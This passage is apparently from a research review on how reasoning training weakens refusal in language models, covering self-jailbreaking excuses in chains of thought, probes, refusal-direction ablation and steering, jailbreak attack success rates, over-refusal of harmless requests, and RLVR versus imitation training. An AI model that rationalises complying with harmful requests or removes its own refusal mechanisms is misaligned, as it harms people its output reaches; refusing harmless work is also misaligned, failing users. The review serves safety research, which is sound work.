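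Other work suggests that the outcome may be predictable before the cliff. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), probes on the reasoning of seven models predicted harmfulness about as well from roughly the first 1,000 tokens as from longer stretches. If the early reasoning already carries that information, the high refusal scores in Yin and colleagues' models may overstate how likely a refusal still was. But longer stretches may have added little because reasoning about harmful requests is short, leaving few tokens after the first 1,000.

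The attention-head results are better evidence than the scores because the team measured the harmful answers directly instead of relying on the probe. But the team switched the heads off only for harmful requests, and Yin and colleagues say that removing many heads can make a model's text collapse, which would also reduce the number of harmful answers.

### Restoring refusal with a few safety examples

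If the machinery for refusing is still there, a model should need very little training to use it again. Yong and Bach took 50 examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 harmful requests with reasoning that works through a safety policy, and mixed them into the thousand examples that had produced s1.1. The new model, Safe-s1.1-7B, refused more than 95% of the StrongREJECT requests and did as well at maths and science as before. The same recipe worked on a Llama model:

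| Attack success rate | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples | Llama-8B with s1 data | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

About 37% of Safe-s1.1-7B's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking sentences. In these responses, the model generated excuses but then refused. Its compliance score had also fallen. In the version of the toy example with a movable threshold, the safety examples would have lowered the threshold without stopping the sentences.

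If fifty examples protect a model against 313 varied requests, the model must be using a sense of harm that it already had, because fifty examples can't teach it every kind of harm. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which three models had attack success rates of 98.5% to 99.1% after fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples. Further training on a single, carefully chosen safety example lowered the rates to between 0% and 16.4%, and each model ended up slightly safer than it had been before the harmful training. One example contains almost no information about which requests to refuse, so the models could evidently still recognise harm.

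It is harder to conclude that the link from harm to refusal also survived. Yong and Bach describe their result as restoring the safety guardrails, but instead of repairing s1.1, they retrained its Qwen parent, which still refused, with safety examples added to the training data. The examples may have prevented the loss of refusal, so the result is little evidence about whether the link remained in s1.1.

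The link between recognising harm and refusing may also be easy to learn from scratch. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that standard refusals are easy to teach because they map very different requests to a narrow range of stock replies, and that this also makes them easy to lose in later harmless training. If so, a model that recognises harm could learn to respond to it with a stock refusal from a few examples, even if it had never done so before.

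The R1 distills provide a rough test of this. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned two of them on 700 safety examples, chosen from 40,000 because the refusal score fell furthest at the end of the reasoning. The attack success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in the Llama-8B distill and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the Qwen-7B distill, and general knowledge scores dropped by a point or less. Unlike Yong and Bach, they repaired models that were already unsafe. Neither distill's parent model had had safety training, so there was probably little or no trained link to recover, but both distills quickly learned to refuse. Neither team measured whether a model that has lost its refusals needs fewer examples than one that never had them, and the argument from quick relearning depends on that difference.

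## The view that the refusal decision moves into the chain of thought

Reasoning training gives a model more time to decide whether to refuse. A chat model has to decide by its first word, but a reasoning model can write many sentences before deciding. Some of the earlier results fit this view. Refusal scores in the poorly aligned models that Yin and colleagues studied stayed high until the last few tokens of the reasoning, and s1.1 became more compliant around each excuse it wrote.

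On this view, the model still has a working refusal mechanism, but it operates at later tokens and depends partly on the text the model has already written. Comparing the model with its parent at the end of the prompt would then be misleading. A researcher might find a shorter refusal direction there than in the parent and conclude that training had eroded it, when the model was only deciding later.

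If this view is right, the model should refuse or comply with the same request depending on which chain of thought it happens to write. The activations at the end of the prompt should predict the outcome poorly, and removing the refusal direction found there should have less effect than in a chat model.

### How much the outcome depends on the reasoning

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the chain of thought affects refusal in four models: the R1 distills of Llama-8B and Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B. They collected 1,946 requests from five benchmarks, some plainly harmful and some borderline, so that the models would refuse some and answer others. GPT-OSS-20B refused most of them, so the team added 500 borderline requests for this experiment, for a total of 2,446.

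For every request, each model wrote five separate chains of thought, and after every chain it wrote five separate answers, which gave up to 25 answers per request. GPT-OSS-20B then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on the StrongREJECT rubric, without seeing the reasoning:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

The refusal term is 1 if the answer declines the request and 0 otherwise. The other two terms are ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores 0, and a detailed, convincing harmful answer scores 1. (One of the four models was grading its own answers here, although on a sample of 200 answers its scores were close to those of GPT-4o-mini, the rubric's usual judge.)

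The team then compared two standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. The first covered all the answers to a request. The second covered the answers that followed a single chain, and was averaged across that request's chains. If the refusal decision comes before the reasoning, the two figures should be about equal. If it depends on the chain, answers that follow the same chain should agree with one another, and the second figure should be much smaller.

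Suppose a model writes two chains of thought, A and B, for one request and gives five answers after each. If every answer after A scores 0 and every answer after B scores 1, the ten scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores within each chain are identical, so the within-chain standard deviation is 0 and the choice of chain explains all the variation.

Now suppose that three of the five answers after chain A score 1, and two of the five after chain B do. Half of the ten scores are still ones, so their standard deviation is still 0.5. Within each chain the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49, so knowing the chain barely helps predict the answer's score.

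The results for the four models were:

| Model | Average score | Spread over all answers | Spread after the same chain | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distill, Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| R1 distill, Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

The last column overstates the effect of the chain, because five answers agree by chance more often than 25 do. If the chain had no influence and each answer independently had a 10% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scored 0, the standard deviation would average about 0.28 over 25 answers but only 0.17 over five. That 38% fall is as large as the one in Qwen3-8B. With scores of 0 and 1, chance can't produce a fall of more than about 60%, however rare harmful answers are, and the fall in GPT-OSS-20B is well above that.

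Individual requests give better evidence than the averages. When asked for help with identity theft, the Llama distill refused every time after three of its five chains and gave a fully harmful answer every time after the other two. If each answer were a coin toss that ignored the chain, the five answers after each chain would agree for all five chains in about one request in a million. Both the Llama distill and GPT-OSS-20B showed roughly this pattern on at least 32 requests.

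So for some requests the chain of thought determines whether the model refuses. But the average spreads are small, which suggests that for most requests a model reaches much the same outcome whichever chain it writes. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the model decides early, because it could reason its way to the same conclusion every time.

### How early the outcome is fixed

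To find where in the chain the outcome settles, the team took 32 of these divided requests for each of the two models. They cut each chain after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. From each cut, the model finished the reasoning and answered ten times. If all ten answers score alike, the text before the cut has already fixed the outcome.

In the Llama distill, the scores converged early in the chain, often after a single sentence. In one example, two opening sentences restated the identity theft request in nearly the same words. When the model continued from each sentence 15 times, its answers averaged 0.98 after one and 0.00 after the other. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the Qwen distill, which learned from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the scores converged gradually during the reasoning.

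The GPT-OSS result fits the view well, since the model seems to work towards a decision as it writes. The distill's result fits less well, because its decision falls only just inside the chain, and a sentence that restates the request contains no reasoning about whether to help. The distill is also almost evenly divided on these requests, so a small random difference in the first few words may determine whether it refuses.

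The two models differ in three ways that could explain the contrast, and Yamaguchi and colleagues say that they can't separate these explanations. DeepSeek trained one model to reason by distillation, while OpenAI trained the other, GPT-OSS-20B, by reinforcement learning. The models also differ in size, with 8 and 20 billion parameters, and only GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules.

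The requests also differ, because the team selected them separately for each model. The paper's printed examples for the distill are mostly plain requests for help with crime or disinformation, while those for GPT-OSS-20B are borderline, such as a request for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be illegal. Any model might take longer to decide on borderline requests, because there is more to weigh.

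### Signs of a decision before the reasoning starts

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) present the strongest evidence against this view in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They tested Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning on 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless requests, and had four safety classifiers vote on whether each final answer was a refusal. They then trained a probe to predict the vote from the model's activations at the first token of the chain of thought.

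The probe predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model and the set of requests. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on refusals and on answers, was 76% to 88%. A second probe given only the text of the first token did little better than chance, so the information was in the activations and not in the choice of word. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near the end of the prompt, where Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction in chat models.

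The rest of the reasoning changed little. Ri and colleagues cut each chain after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, sampled eight final answers from each cut, and measured how much the answers disagreed:

disagreement = 4 × q × (1 − q)

q is the share of the eight answers that are refusals. The result is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if they split evenly, and it would average 0.875 if each answer were a fair coin toss. In all four models, the average was below 0.2 after the first fifth of the chain of thought.

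The chains of thought often switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but about 74% of these switches came when at least 95% of the answers sampled from that point already agreed on whether to refuse or comply. Much of what looks like deliberation in a chain of thought therefore has little or no effect on the outcome.

These findings conflict less with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues than they first appear to. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests, most of which a model handles fairly consistently, while the resampling experiment used only requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. A decision made in the first sentence, as in the Llama distill, would also look settled a fifth of the way through the chain. The two studies differ most over GPT-OSS-20B, where the gradual decisions may be limited to a small number of borderline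 requests.

Being able to predict an outcome early also doesn't show that the model has already decided. A probe that detects how dangerous a request looks could predict the decision before the model makes it. This objection applies less to Ri and colleagues' probe than to the one Yin and colleagues used, because Ri and colleagues also scored theirs separately on harmful and harmless requests. But some harmful requests are more obviously harmful than others, so even within that group the probe could be relying on how dangerous a request looks.

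In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) ran a causal test on a different kind of decision, whether a reasoning model calls an external tool such as a search engine. A probe could often read the choice before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed activations along the direction that encoded the choice, the model changed its decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, and often justified the new decision in its chain of thought. This suggests that an early internal decision can shape the reasoning that follows, although the effect varied widely and nobody has shown that refusal works the same way.

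Ri and colleagues also compared each model's answers with and without a chain of thought. The majority outcome stayed the same for between 70% and 97% of requests. Where it changed, reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, and made the other three models more likely to answer both. Reasoning seems to have changed how willing these models were to help, without making them better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

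In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the 7-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter R1 distills, by contrast, were unsafe only when they wrote a chain of thought. With the chain enabled, the three distills failed to refuse 54% to 64% of a set of disguised harmful requests. So something in the chain overrides the refusal these models would otherwise have given. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3 models also become less safe with thinking on.

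Chen and colleagues responded by training models to decide before they start reasoning. They trained a small classifier to predict which requests a safe model refuses, then used its outputs as an extra training signal for the reasoning model's activations on the prompt. On the StrongREJECT requests, the attack success rate of the three distills fell from 51–66% to 5–7%. The training also included direct refusals of harmful requests, which would have lowered the rate anyway, so the result doesn't show how much the early decision contributed.

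### Refusal directions in the prompt and in the reasoning

If refusal has spread into the chain of thought, its direction there might differ from the one at the end of the prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed both directions for each of their four models. They compared activations on cases that a model consistently refused with activations on cases that it consistently answered, rather than comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Nearly all the requests were harmful or borderline, so the resulting directions are less likely to represent harmfulness instead of refusal.

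The cosine similarity between the two directions was generally low in all four models, and the team suggests that several directions contribute to refusal. The view predicts low similarity, but this result is weak evidence by itself. The activations at the end of the prompt come from a few fixed template tokens, while those in the chain of thought are averaged over everything the model wrote, so they also reflect its style. Two directions computed from such different tokens could differ even if they played the same role in refusal.

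Directional ablation is a better test because it shows what refusal depends on. The team used 24 requests that all four models normally refuse, and removed either the direction from the prompt or the direction from the reasoning. A refusal mechanism that had moved into the chain should depend mainly on the reasoning direction. The average StrongREJECT scores afterwards were:

| Model | Prompt direction removed | Reasoning direction removed |
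|---|---|---|
| R1 distill, Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| R1 distill, Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Only the Llama distill showed the predicted pattern. In the other three models, refusal depended on the prompt direction at least as much as on the reasoning direction, although with 24 requests the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A separate study of the Llama distill, *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026), found that the written reasoning helps sustain refusal. Steering the model against refusal reversed 39% of its refusals when the original chain of thought was kept and 70% when there was no chain of thought.

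Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that directional ablation works less reliably in reasoning models than in chat models. They base the comparison on results published by Arditi and colleagues and did not run the same tests on a chat model. When they removed the prompt direction from GPT-OSS-20B, about 40% of its chains never finished, and some of them looped or turned into gibberish. The team scored these chains 0, the same as a refusal, while the finished answers scored uniformly high. The lower average in that model therefore reflects damage to its writing more than surviving refusal.

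Ablation also reduced general ability more in these models than in chat models, whose scores on knowledge and maths tests Arditi and colleagues had found to change little. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the reasoning direction and tested the models on a school maths competition, graduate-level science questions and hard reasoning puzzles. Scores typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, with two exceptions among the twelve results. The team attributes the drops to refusal and reasoning sharing some of the same representation.

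The difference may come partly from the tests. A chat model can answer many knowledge questions in a few words, while a competition problem requires thousands of tokens, over which small disturbances can accumulate. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports that small changes to activations during the reasoning can flip the final answers of R1 distills in ordinary question answering, not refusal. Interfering with any direction that is active throughout a long chain of thought might therefore cause a loss of 5% to 30%. The team that measured this loss did not report the loss from removing a random direction.

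### Safety training that includes reasoning

None of these experiments controlled how the models learned to reason. Nguyen and colleagues did, using three methods to train the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse. Plain supervised fine-tuning used 16,000 harmless requests and 4,000 from a safety dataset. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning added chains of thought before the replies, in which GPT-4o explained why a request was safe or harmful. Preference optimisation used pairs of better and worse replies to the same request. Because it needed a different data format, its 11,179 requests only partly match those used for the other two methods.

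The table gives attack success rates on 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and 420 from StrongREJECT. Most of the StrongREJECT requests are wrapped in known jailbreaks. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding requests from XSTest that the model refused.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (base) | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
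| | Plain fine-tuning | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | With reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | Preference | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None (base) | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | With reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | Preference | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None (base) | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
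| | With reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | Preference | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

In all three models, adding reasoning to fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate on StrongREJECT and reduced refusals of harmless requests. The change was clearest in Gemma, which refused 36.0% of the harmless requests after plain fine-tuning and 0.8% after fine-tuning with reasoning. On WildJailbreak, reasoning helped only a little or not at all.

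The refusal directions differed too. In each model, the directions from plain fine-tuning and preference optimisation were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the first two were strongest in the middle-to-late layers and then weakened, while the reasoning-trained direction strengthened gradually through the network. Strength here is the length of the direction divided by the typical size of the activations at that layer. Gemma followed this pattern less closely.

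Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that refusal depends on. They replaced a component's output on a harmful request with its output on a harmless one and measured how far the model moved from refusing to answering. An effect of +1 means the swap accounts for the whole difference, and a negative effect means the component works against refusal. In Llama, the largest effect came from an attention head (−0.33) after plain fine-tuning and from an MLP block near the end of the network (+0.90) after training with reasoning.

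Gemma's refusals also came to depend mainly on MLP blocks, although the most influential block worked against refusal (−0.44). Qwen's refusals depended mainly on MLP blocks regardless of how the team trained the model, so the shift appears in two of the three models.

This is the best-controlled evidence that training with reasoning changes how a model refuses, but it concerns safety training. The added chains of thought discuss whether to help with a request, and many end in a refusal. Training on maths solutions includes no such text. The models in this experiment are therefore closer to GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety rules, than to s1.1 or the R1 distills. The experiment also started from base models, which had little refusal behaviour, so it shows that reasoning can help build a different kind of refusal, not that it moves an existing one.

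The results also do not show that the decision happens in the written reasoning. In the paper's printed examples, the reasoning-trained Llama refused a plainly harmful request without writing a chain of thought, yet this model had the largest shift towards MLP blocks. Nguyen and colleagues note that testing whether refusal depends on the chain's content would require interventions on its individual tokens, which they did not attempt. The Qwen comparison is also harder to interpret because the team turned thinking mode on for the reasoning-trained version and off for the other two.

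### Whether refusal was ever in one place

The view contrasts reasoning models, whose refusal is spread out, with chat models, whose refusal lies along one direction. It is doubtful that refusal in chat models lies along one direction, because Joad and colleagues found several refusal directions, all in ordinary chat models. Ablation was also incomplete in those models, so incomplete ablation isn't unique to reasoning models.

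Joad and colleagues also explain how refusal can look like both one direction and several. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active in nearly every kind of refusal, while others appeared only in particular kinds, such as legal disclaimers or short replies that express confusion. Pushing the activations along any refusal direction strengthens the shared features, which makes the model refuse. The specialised features affect how it words the refusal.

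*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar division between refusing because a request is unsafe and refusing because the model doesn't know the answer. The two kinds of refusal have partly separate directions. Steering along either direction generally increased refusals in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and the choice of direction affected the reason the model gave.

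A reasoning model's representation of refusal may be no more complicated than a chat model's. Reblitz-Richardson measured the effective dimensions of the activations at the template tokens where a model commits to refusing or answering, and found between 8 and 15 in each of three chat models and in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. If reasoning had spread refusal much more widely, one might expect GPT-OSS-20B to stand out. However, the number of dimensions doesn't show when the model decides, so the decision could still happen later without its representation becoming more complex.

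Showing that refusal has moved also requires measuring it in a safety-trained parent and its reasoning-trained successor, both at the end of the prompt and in the chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead compared four finished models with one another, and Ri and colleagues compared finished models with and without their chains of thought. The Llama distill, which gives the view its best support, was trained from a base model that refused only about a fifth of harmful requests. Its refusals may have depended on the chain of thought from the start, because it learned most of them with one.

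## The view that imitation training, not reinforcement learning, does the damage

The Llama distill probably learned most of its refusals by copying its teacher, but copying may also be the main reason other reasoning models have lost refusals. On this view, supervised fine-tuning on another model's traces causes most of the harm, and learning to reason causes little by itself. A developer who used only RLVR would therefore get a better reasoner that refuses about as often as the model it was trained from.

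This view is plausible because RLVR mostly strengthens or weakens habits the model already has, while supervised fine-tuning pushes it towards the teacher's choice of every token, whether or not that token matters for the answer. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths questions with each method. Reinforcement learning mainly changed how the model used words that connect the steps of an argument, such as "But" and "So". Supervised fine-tuning changed its use of a wide range of words, including many unrelated to the task.

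### A theorem about rewards and safety

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, make the fullest case for this view, with a theorem and a set of experiments. The theorem describes a model that answers a question in two stages. It first picks a path r, meaning a general pattern of reasoning, and then writes the tokens. Each path has a fixed chance g(r) of producing a correct answer and a fixed chance s(r) of producing a safe one. RLVR then maximises

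average success − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how heavily training penalises that movement. The model that does best on this objective picks each path with probability

p_new(r) = p_old(r) × exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each path by a factor that depends only on how often the path succeeds. Safety doesn't appear in the formula, so if safety and success are statistically independent across paths, average safety stays where it was.

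Two paths are enough to see this. Suppose a model takes a careful path half the time and a hasty one the other half, and that β is 0.5 (all the numbers are invented):

| Path | Old probability | Success | exp(success/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.50 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.77 |
| Hasty | 0.50 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.23 |

Average success rises from 0.50 to 0.66. If both paths are safe 90% of the time, average safety stays at 0.90 however much probability training moves between them. If the careful path is safe only 60% of the time and the other still 90%, average safety falls from 0.75 to 0.67, because training favours the less safe path. With only two paths and different success rates, safety is independent of success only if both paths are equally safe.

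Cho and colleagues also derive the size of the change when success and safety are related:

change in average safety = covariance of s and w / average of w

where w is exp(g/β). In the example, this is −0.26 / 3.22, or about −0.08, which matches the fall from 0.75 to 0.67. They add a worst-case limit based on how far the path probabilities have moved. Here it would allow a change of up to 0.54, so it is much looser than the exact formula.

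A maths checker gives no reward for any response to a harmful request, so g is 0 on every path and training multiplies the probability of every path by exp(0), which is 1. The model should then refuse these requests exactly as often as its parent.

### Six reinforcement learning models and their parents

To test the prediction, Cho and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with the models they started from. Six had been trained with RLVR on maths or code, and two, OpenThinker and s1.1, with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. The researchers gave the models 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets and used a classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful. Averaged over models and prompts, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers by 24.75 percentage points, while RLVR seemed to lower it by 3.2 points.

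The average for RLVR depends heavily on which parents it includes. Weighting each test set by its number of prompts reproduces both pooled figures from the paper's results for individual models, so it is possible to see where the figures come from (the changes are in percentage points, calculated before rounding):

| Model | Training | Parent | Parent's harmful rate | Model's harmful rate | Change |
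|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | RLVR | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-Math-7B | RLVR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (maths base) | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Cho and colleagues' REINFORCE model | RLVR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (maths base) | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| CodeR1-7B | RLVR | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Cho and colleagues' 7B model | RLVR | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
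| Cho and colleagues' 32B model | RLVR | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
| OpenThinker-32B | Supervised | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
| s1.1-32B | Supervised | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |

The pooled improvement comes entirely from the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests, so there was little refusal for training to remove and plenty of room for the models to get safer. The other four RLVR models all became slightly more harmful. Only three of the six started from instruction-tuned parents, and their harmfulness rate rose by 2.3 points on average.

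Both supervised models, by contrast, started from a parent with safety training, so the fairer comparison is between an increase of about 2 points after RLVR and one of about 25 points after supervised fine-tuning. The gap is still large and is the best evidence for the view, but this comparison does not support the idea that RLVR improves safety.

The paper's significance test doesn't contradict this. It tests only whether harmfulness rose across the pool, so the large improvements in the two maths models can hide small losses in the others. All the models also answered through a bare template that had no system message and included an instruction to think step by step. Cho and colleagues found that the template affected the harmfulness scores, so an instruction-tuned model might refuse more in its usual chat format.

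### One parent and three successors

Three of the successors share the parent Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which makes them the cleanest comparison in the study. The next table gives their harmfulness rates on I-BeaverTails, the largest test set with 1,000 prompts, alongside their scores on two maths tests:

| Model | Harmful answers | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (parent) | 9.9% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
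| RLVR | 15.7% | 82.2% | 16.7% |
| OpenThinker | 27.5% | 93.2% | 60.0% |
| s1.1 | 50.3% | 91.6% | 53.3% |

The RLVR model got worse on I-BeaverTails, where its rate rose by 5.8 points. That is roughly four times the standard error of the difference, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The supervised models got much worse on the same set, by 17.6 and 40.4 points. On the four smaller sets, the RLVR model's rate stayed within 2.5 points of the parent's, falling slightly on two, rising slightly on one and staying the same on the other.

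The maths scores suggest another reason for the gap. RLVR hardly improved the 32B model, which solved one more of the 30 problems on a competition test (AIME 2024). The supervised models solved about four times as many as their parent. A method that barely changes a model will barely change its refusals, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of how much the model learned.

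Cho and colleagues have no example of RLVR producing a large measured gain in reasoning in a model that started out safe. Of their other RLVR models, the 7B model that started from an instruction-tuned parent got slightly worse on two of the three maths tests. The two models whose maths improved a lot, both from SimpleRL-Zoo, had parents without safety training. Cho and colleagues don't report CodeR1's scores on the reasoning tests.

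Reinforcement learning can teach as much as supervised fine-tuning, but it doesn't always. When Huan and colleagues trained models on identical maths questions, the RL model scored 55.7% on AIME 2024 and the supervised one 52.0%. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found the opposite in a matched comparison, with 66.0% after supervised fine-tuning and under 20% after reinforcement learning, but warns that the two runs differed in total compute and other settings. Neither experiment tested refusal, so they don't show how much safety either method loses for each point gained in maths.

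If imitation itself did the damage, training on more examples should do more damage. But of the two supervised models, s1.1 lost more than twice as much safety as OpenThinker, though it trained on about a thousand reasoning examples and OpenThinker on about 114,000. The difference could come from what the examples contain or how the developers trained on them.

### What the theorem leaves out

Cho and colleagues' proof finds the best distribution over paths separately for each prompt, as if the model stored its behaviour on every prompt independently. But a real model uses the same weights for all prompts. Training adjusts those weights on maths questions, and the KL penalty measures changes in the model's outputs only on those questions. If an adjustment also makes the model more willing to help with a crime, that change affects neither the reward nor the penalty.

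Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, so the odds of complying are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a single internal quantity controls how readily the model attempts any task. Maths training rewards attempting the task, which strengthens this quantity and multiplies the odds of complying by 2.7 on every prompt. The model now complies with the harmful request 23% of the time, even though training included no harmful requests. The theorem predicts 10% because it cannot represent a quantity that several prompts share.

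The penalty is also weaker in practice than in the theorem. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for their 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B one. In the two-path example, a β of 0.0001 would multiply the probability of the careful path relative to the hasty one by e^6000, and the model would take the careful path every time. If that path were the less safe one, average safety would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. Real training stops long before it reaches this optimum, and Cho and colleagues stopped early on purpose. Stopping early may well keep a model close to its parent, but then the protection comes from the short training run rather than the formula.

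The usual algorithms also don't maximise the theorem's objective directly. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) points out that GRPO, the algorithm behind most RLVR models, maximises a substitute objective at each step because the original is hard to optimise. Some developers drop the KL penalty altogether, as in a GRPO run described in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026). This sets β to zero, where the theorem's formula is undefined. DeepSeek's reference copy for R1-Zero moved during training, so it didn't tie the model to its starting point either.

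Reinforcement learning can also remove a safety habit when the reward conflicts with the habit on the same prompts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) trained an agent to handle medication refills. Supervised fine-tuning first taught it a protocol with more questions, which helped in high-risk cases but lowered its overall score from +0.386 to +0.318, mostly because it asked low-risk patients too many questions. GRPO then raised the overall score to +0.431 by making the agent ask fewer questions, but the score in high-risk cases fell to +0.032, below the +0.151 the model scored before either stage of training.

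In this case supervised fine-tuning taught the safety behaviour and reinforcement learning eroded it, the reverse of what the view predicts. The case shows that the independence assumption can fail badly and that an average can hide the failure. It doesn't test refusal after maths training, because the agent's reward covered the conversations where caution mattered.

### Reinforcement learning models that answer harmful requests

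Yong and Bach's sample seems to contain direct counterexamples. They describe two of the models, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, as trained only by reinforcement learning, and both gave many more harmful answers than the models listed as their starting points. If those starting points were listed correctly, RLVR alone would have greatly reduced refusal.

Nemotron, however, started from an R1 distill, so it had already been trained by imitation before reinforcement learning began. A supporter of the imitation view could therefore blame the imitation training for the harmful answers.

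Huan and colleagues say they trained UniReason, the RL model, from Qwen3-14B-Base, though Yong and Bach's appendix lists its starting model only as "Qwen3". Because Qwen3-14B-Base is a base model, UniReason had little safety training to lose. Its harmful answers show that RLVR on maths doesn't create reliable refusal, but they are almost no evidence about whether RLVR removes it.

UniReason does weaken one version of the imitation view. Yong and Bach print an example in which it uses an educational purpose as an excuse for answering a harmful request. It had learned from a checker and its own text, without a teacher's traces, so models can pick up this habit without supervised fine-tuning on reasoning. (The pretraining data could have contained similar text.)

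Huan and colleagues also looked at how much each kind of training changed the model internally. They took the activations at each layer, projected them onto the two directions in which they varied most, and measured how far the average position moved from its place in the parent:

| Training | Maths | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, teacher's answers with thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
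| Supervised, teacher's answers without thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

Reinforcement learning moved the activations least in every column, which fits the view. But harmful requests probably resemble the non-reasoning tasks most, and on those tasks reinforcement learning moved the activations almost as far as supervised fine-tuning on full reasoning traces did. The two trained models differed much more in their behaviour on those tasks than in how far their activations moved. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the parent model scored 69.2%, the RL model 70.0% and the model fine-tuned on full reasoning traces 42.3%.

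Two directions can capture only a small part of a model's activations, and refusal could depend on other directions. The experiment also started from a base model and included no harmful requests. It shows that supervised fine-tuning disrupts a model's general behaviour more than reinforcement learning does, which makes greater damage to refusal plausible, but it doesn't measure that damage.

### What a student copies from its teacher

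If imitation training does the damage, it evidently doesn't need harmful examples. Zhu and colleagues used keywords to screen the 10,000 reasoning traces that made their Qwen models less safe. The screen flagged only 146, nearly all because chemistry or science problems mentioned the poison ricin. The traces must have changed refusal some other way, perhaps through the habits of reasoning they demonstrate or simply because training on them changed the model.

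*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* gives some evidence for habits. The paper used rules to count how often models made excuses for answering harmful requests. They rarely did so before training, more often after training on answers without a chain of thought, and much more often after training on long chains. Across checkpoints of the long-chain model, the rate of these excuses rose with the attack success rate, but the model trained without chains of thought showed no such relationship. The contrast between the two runs is more informative than the correlation, which has the same weakness as the correlation between RAS and lost refusal.

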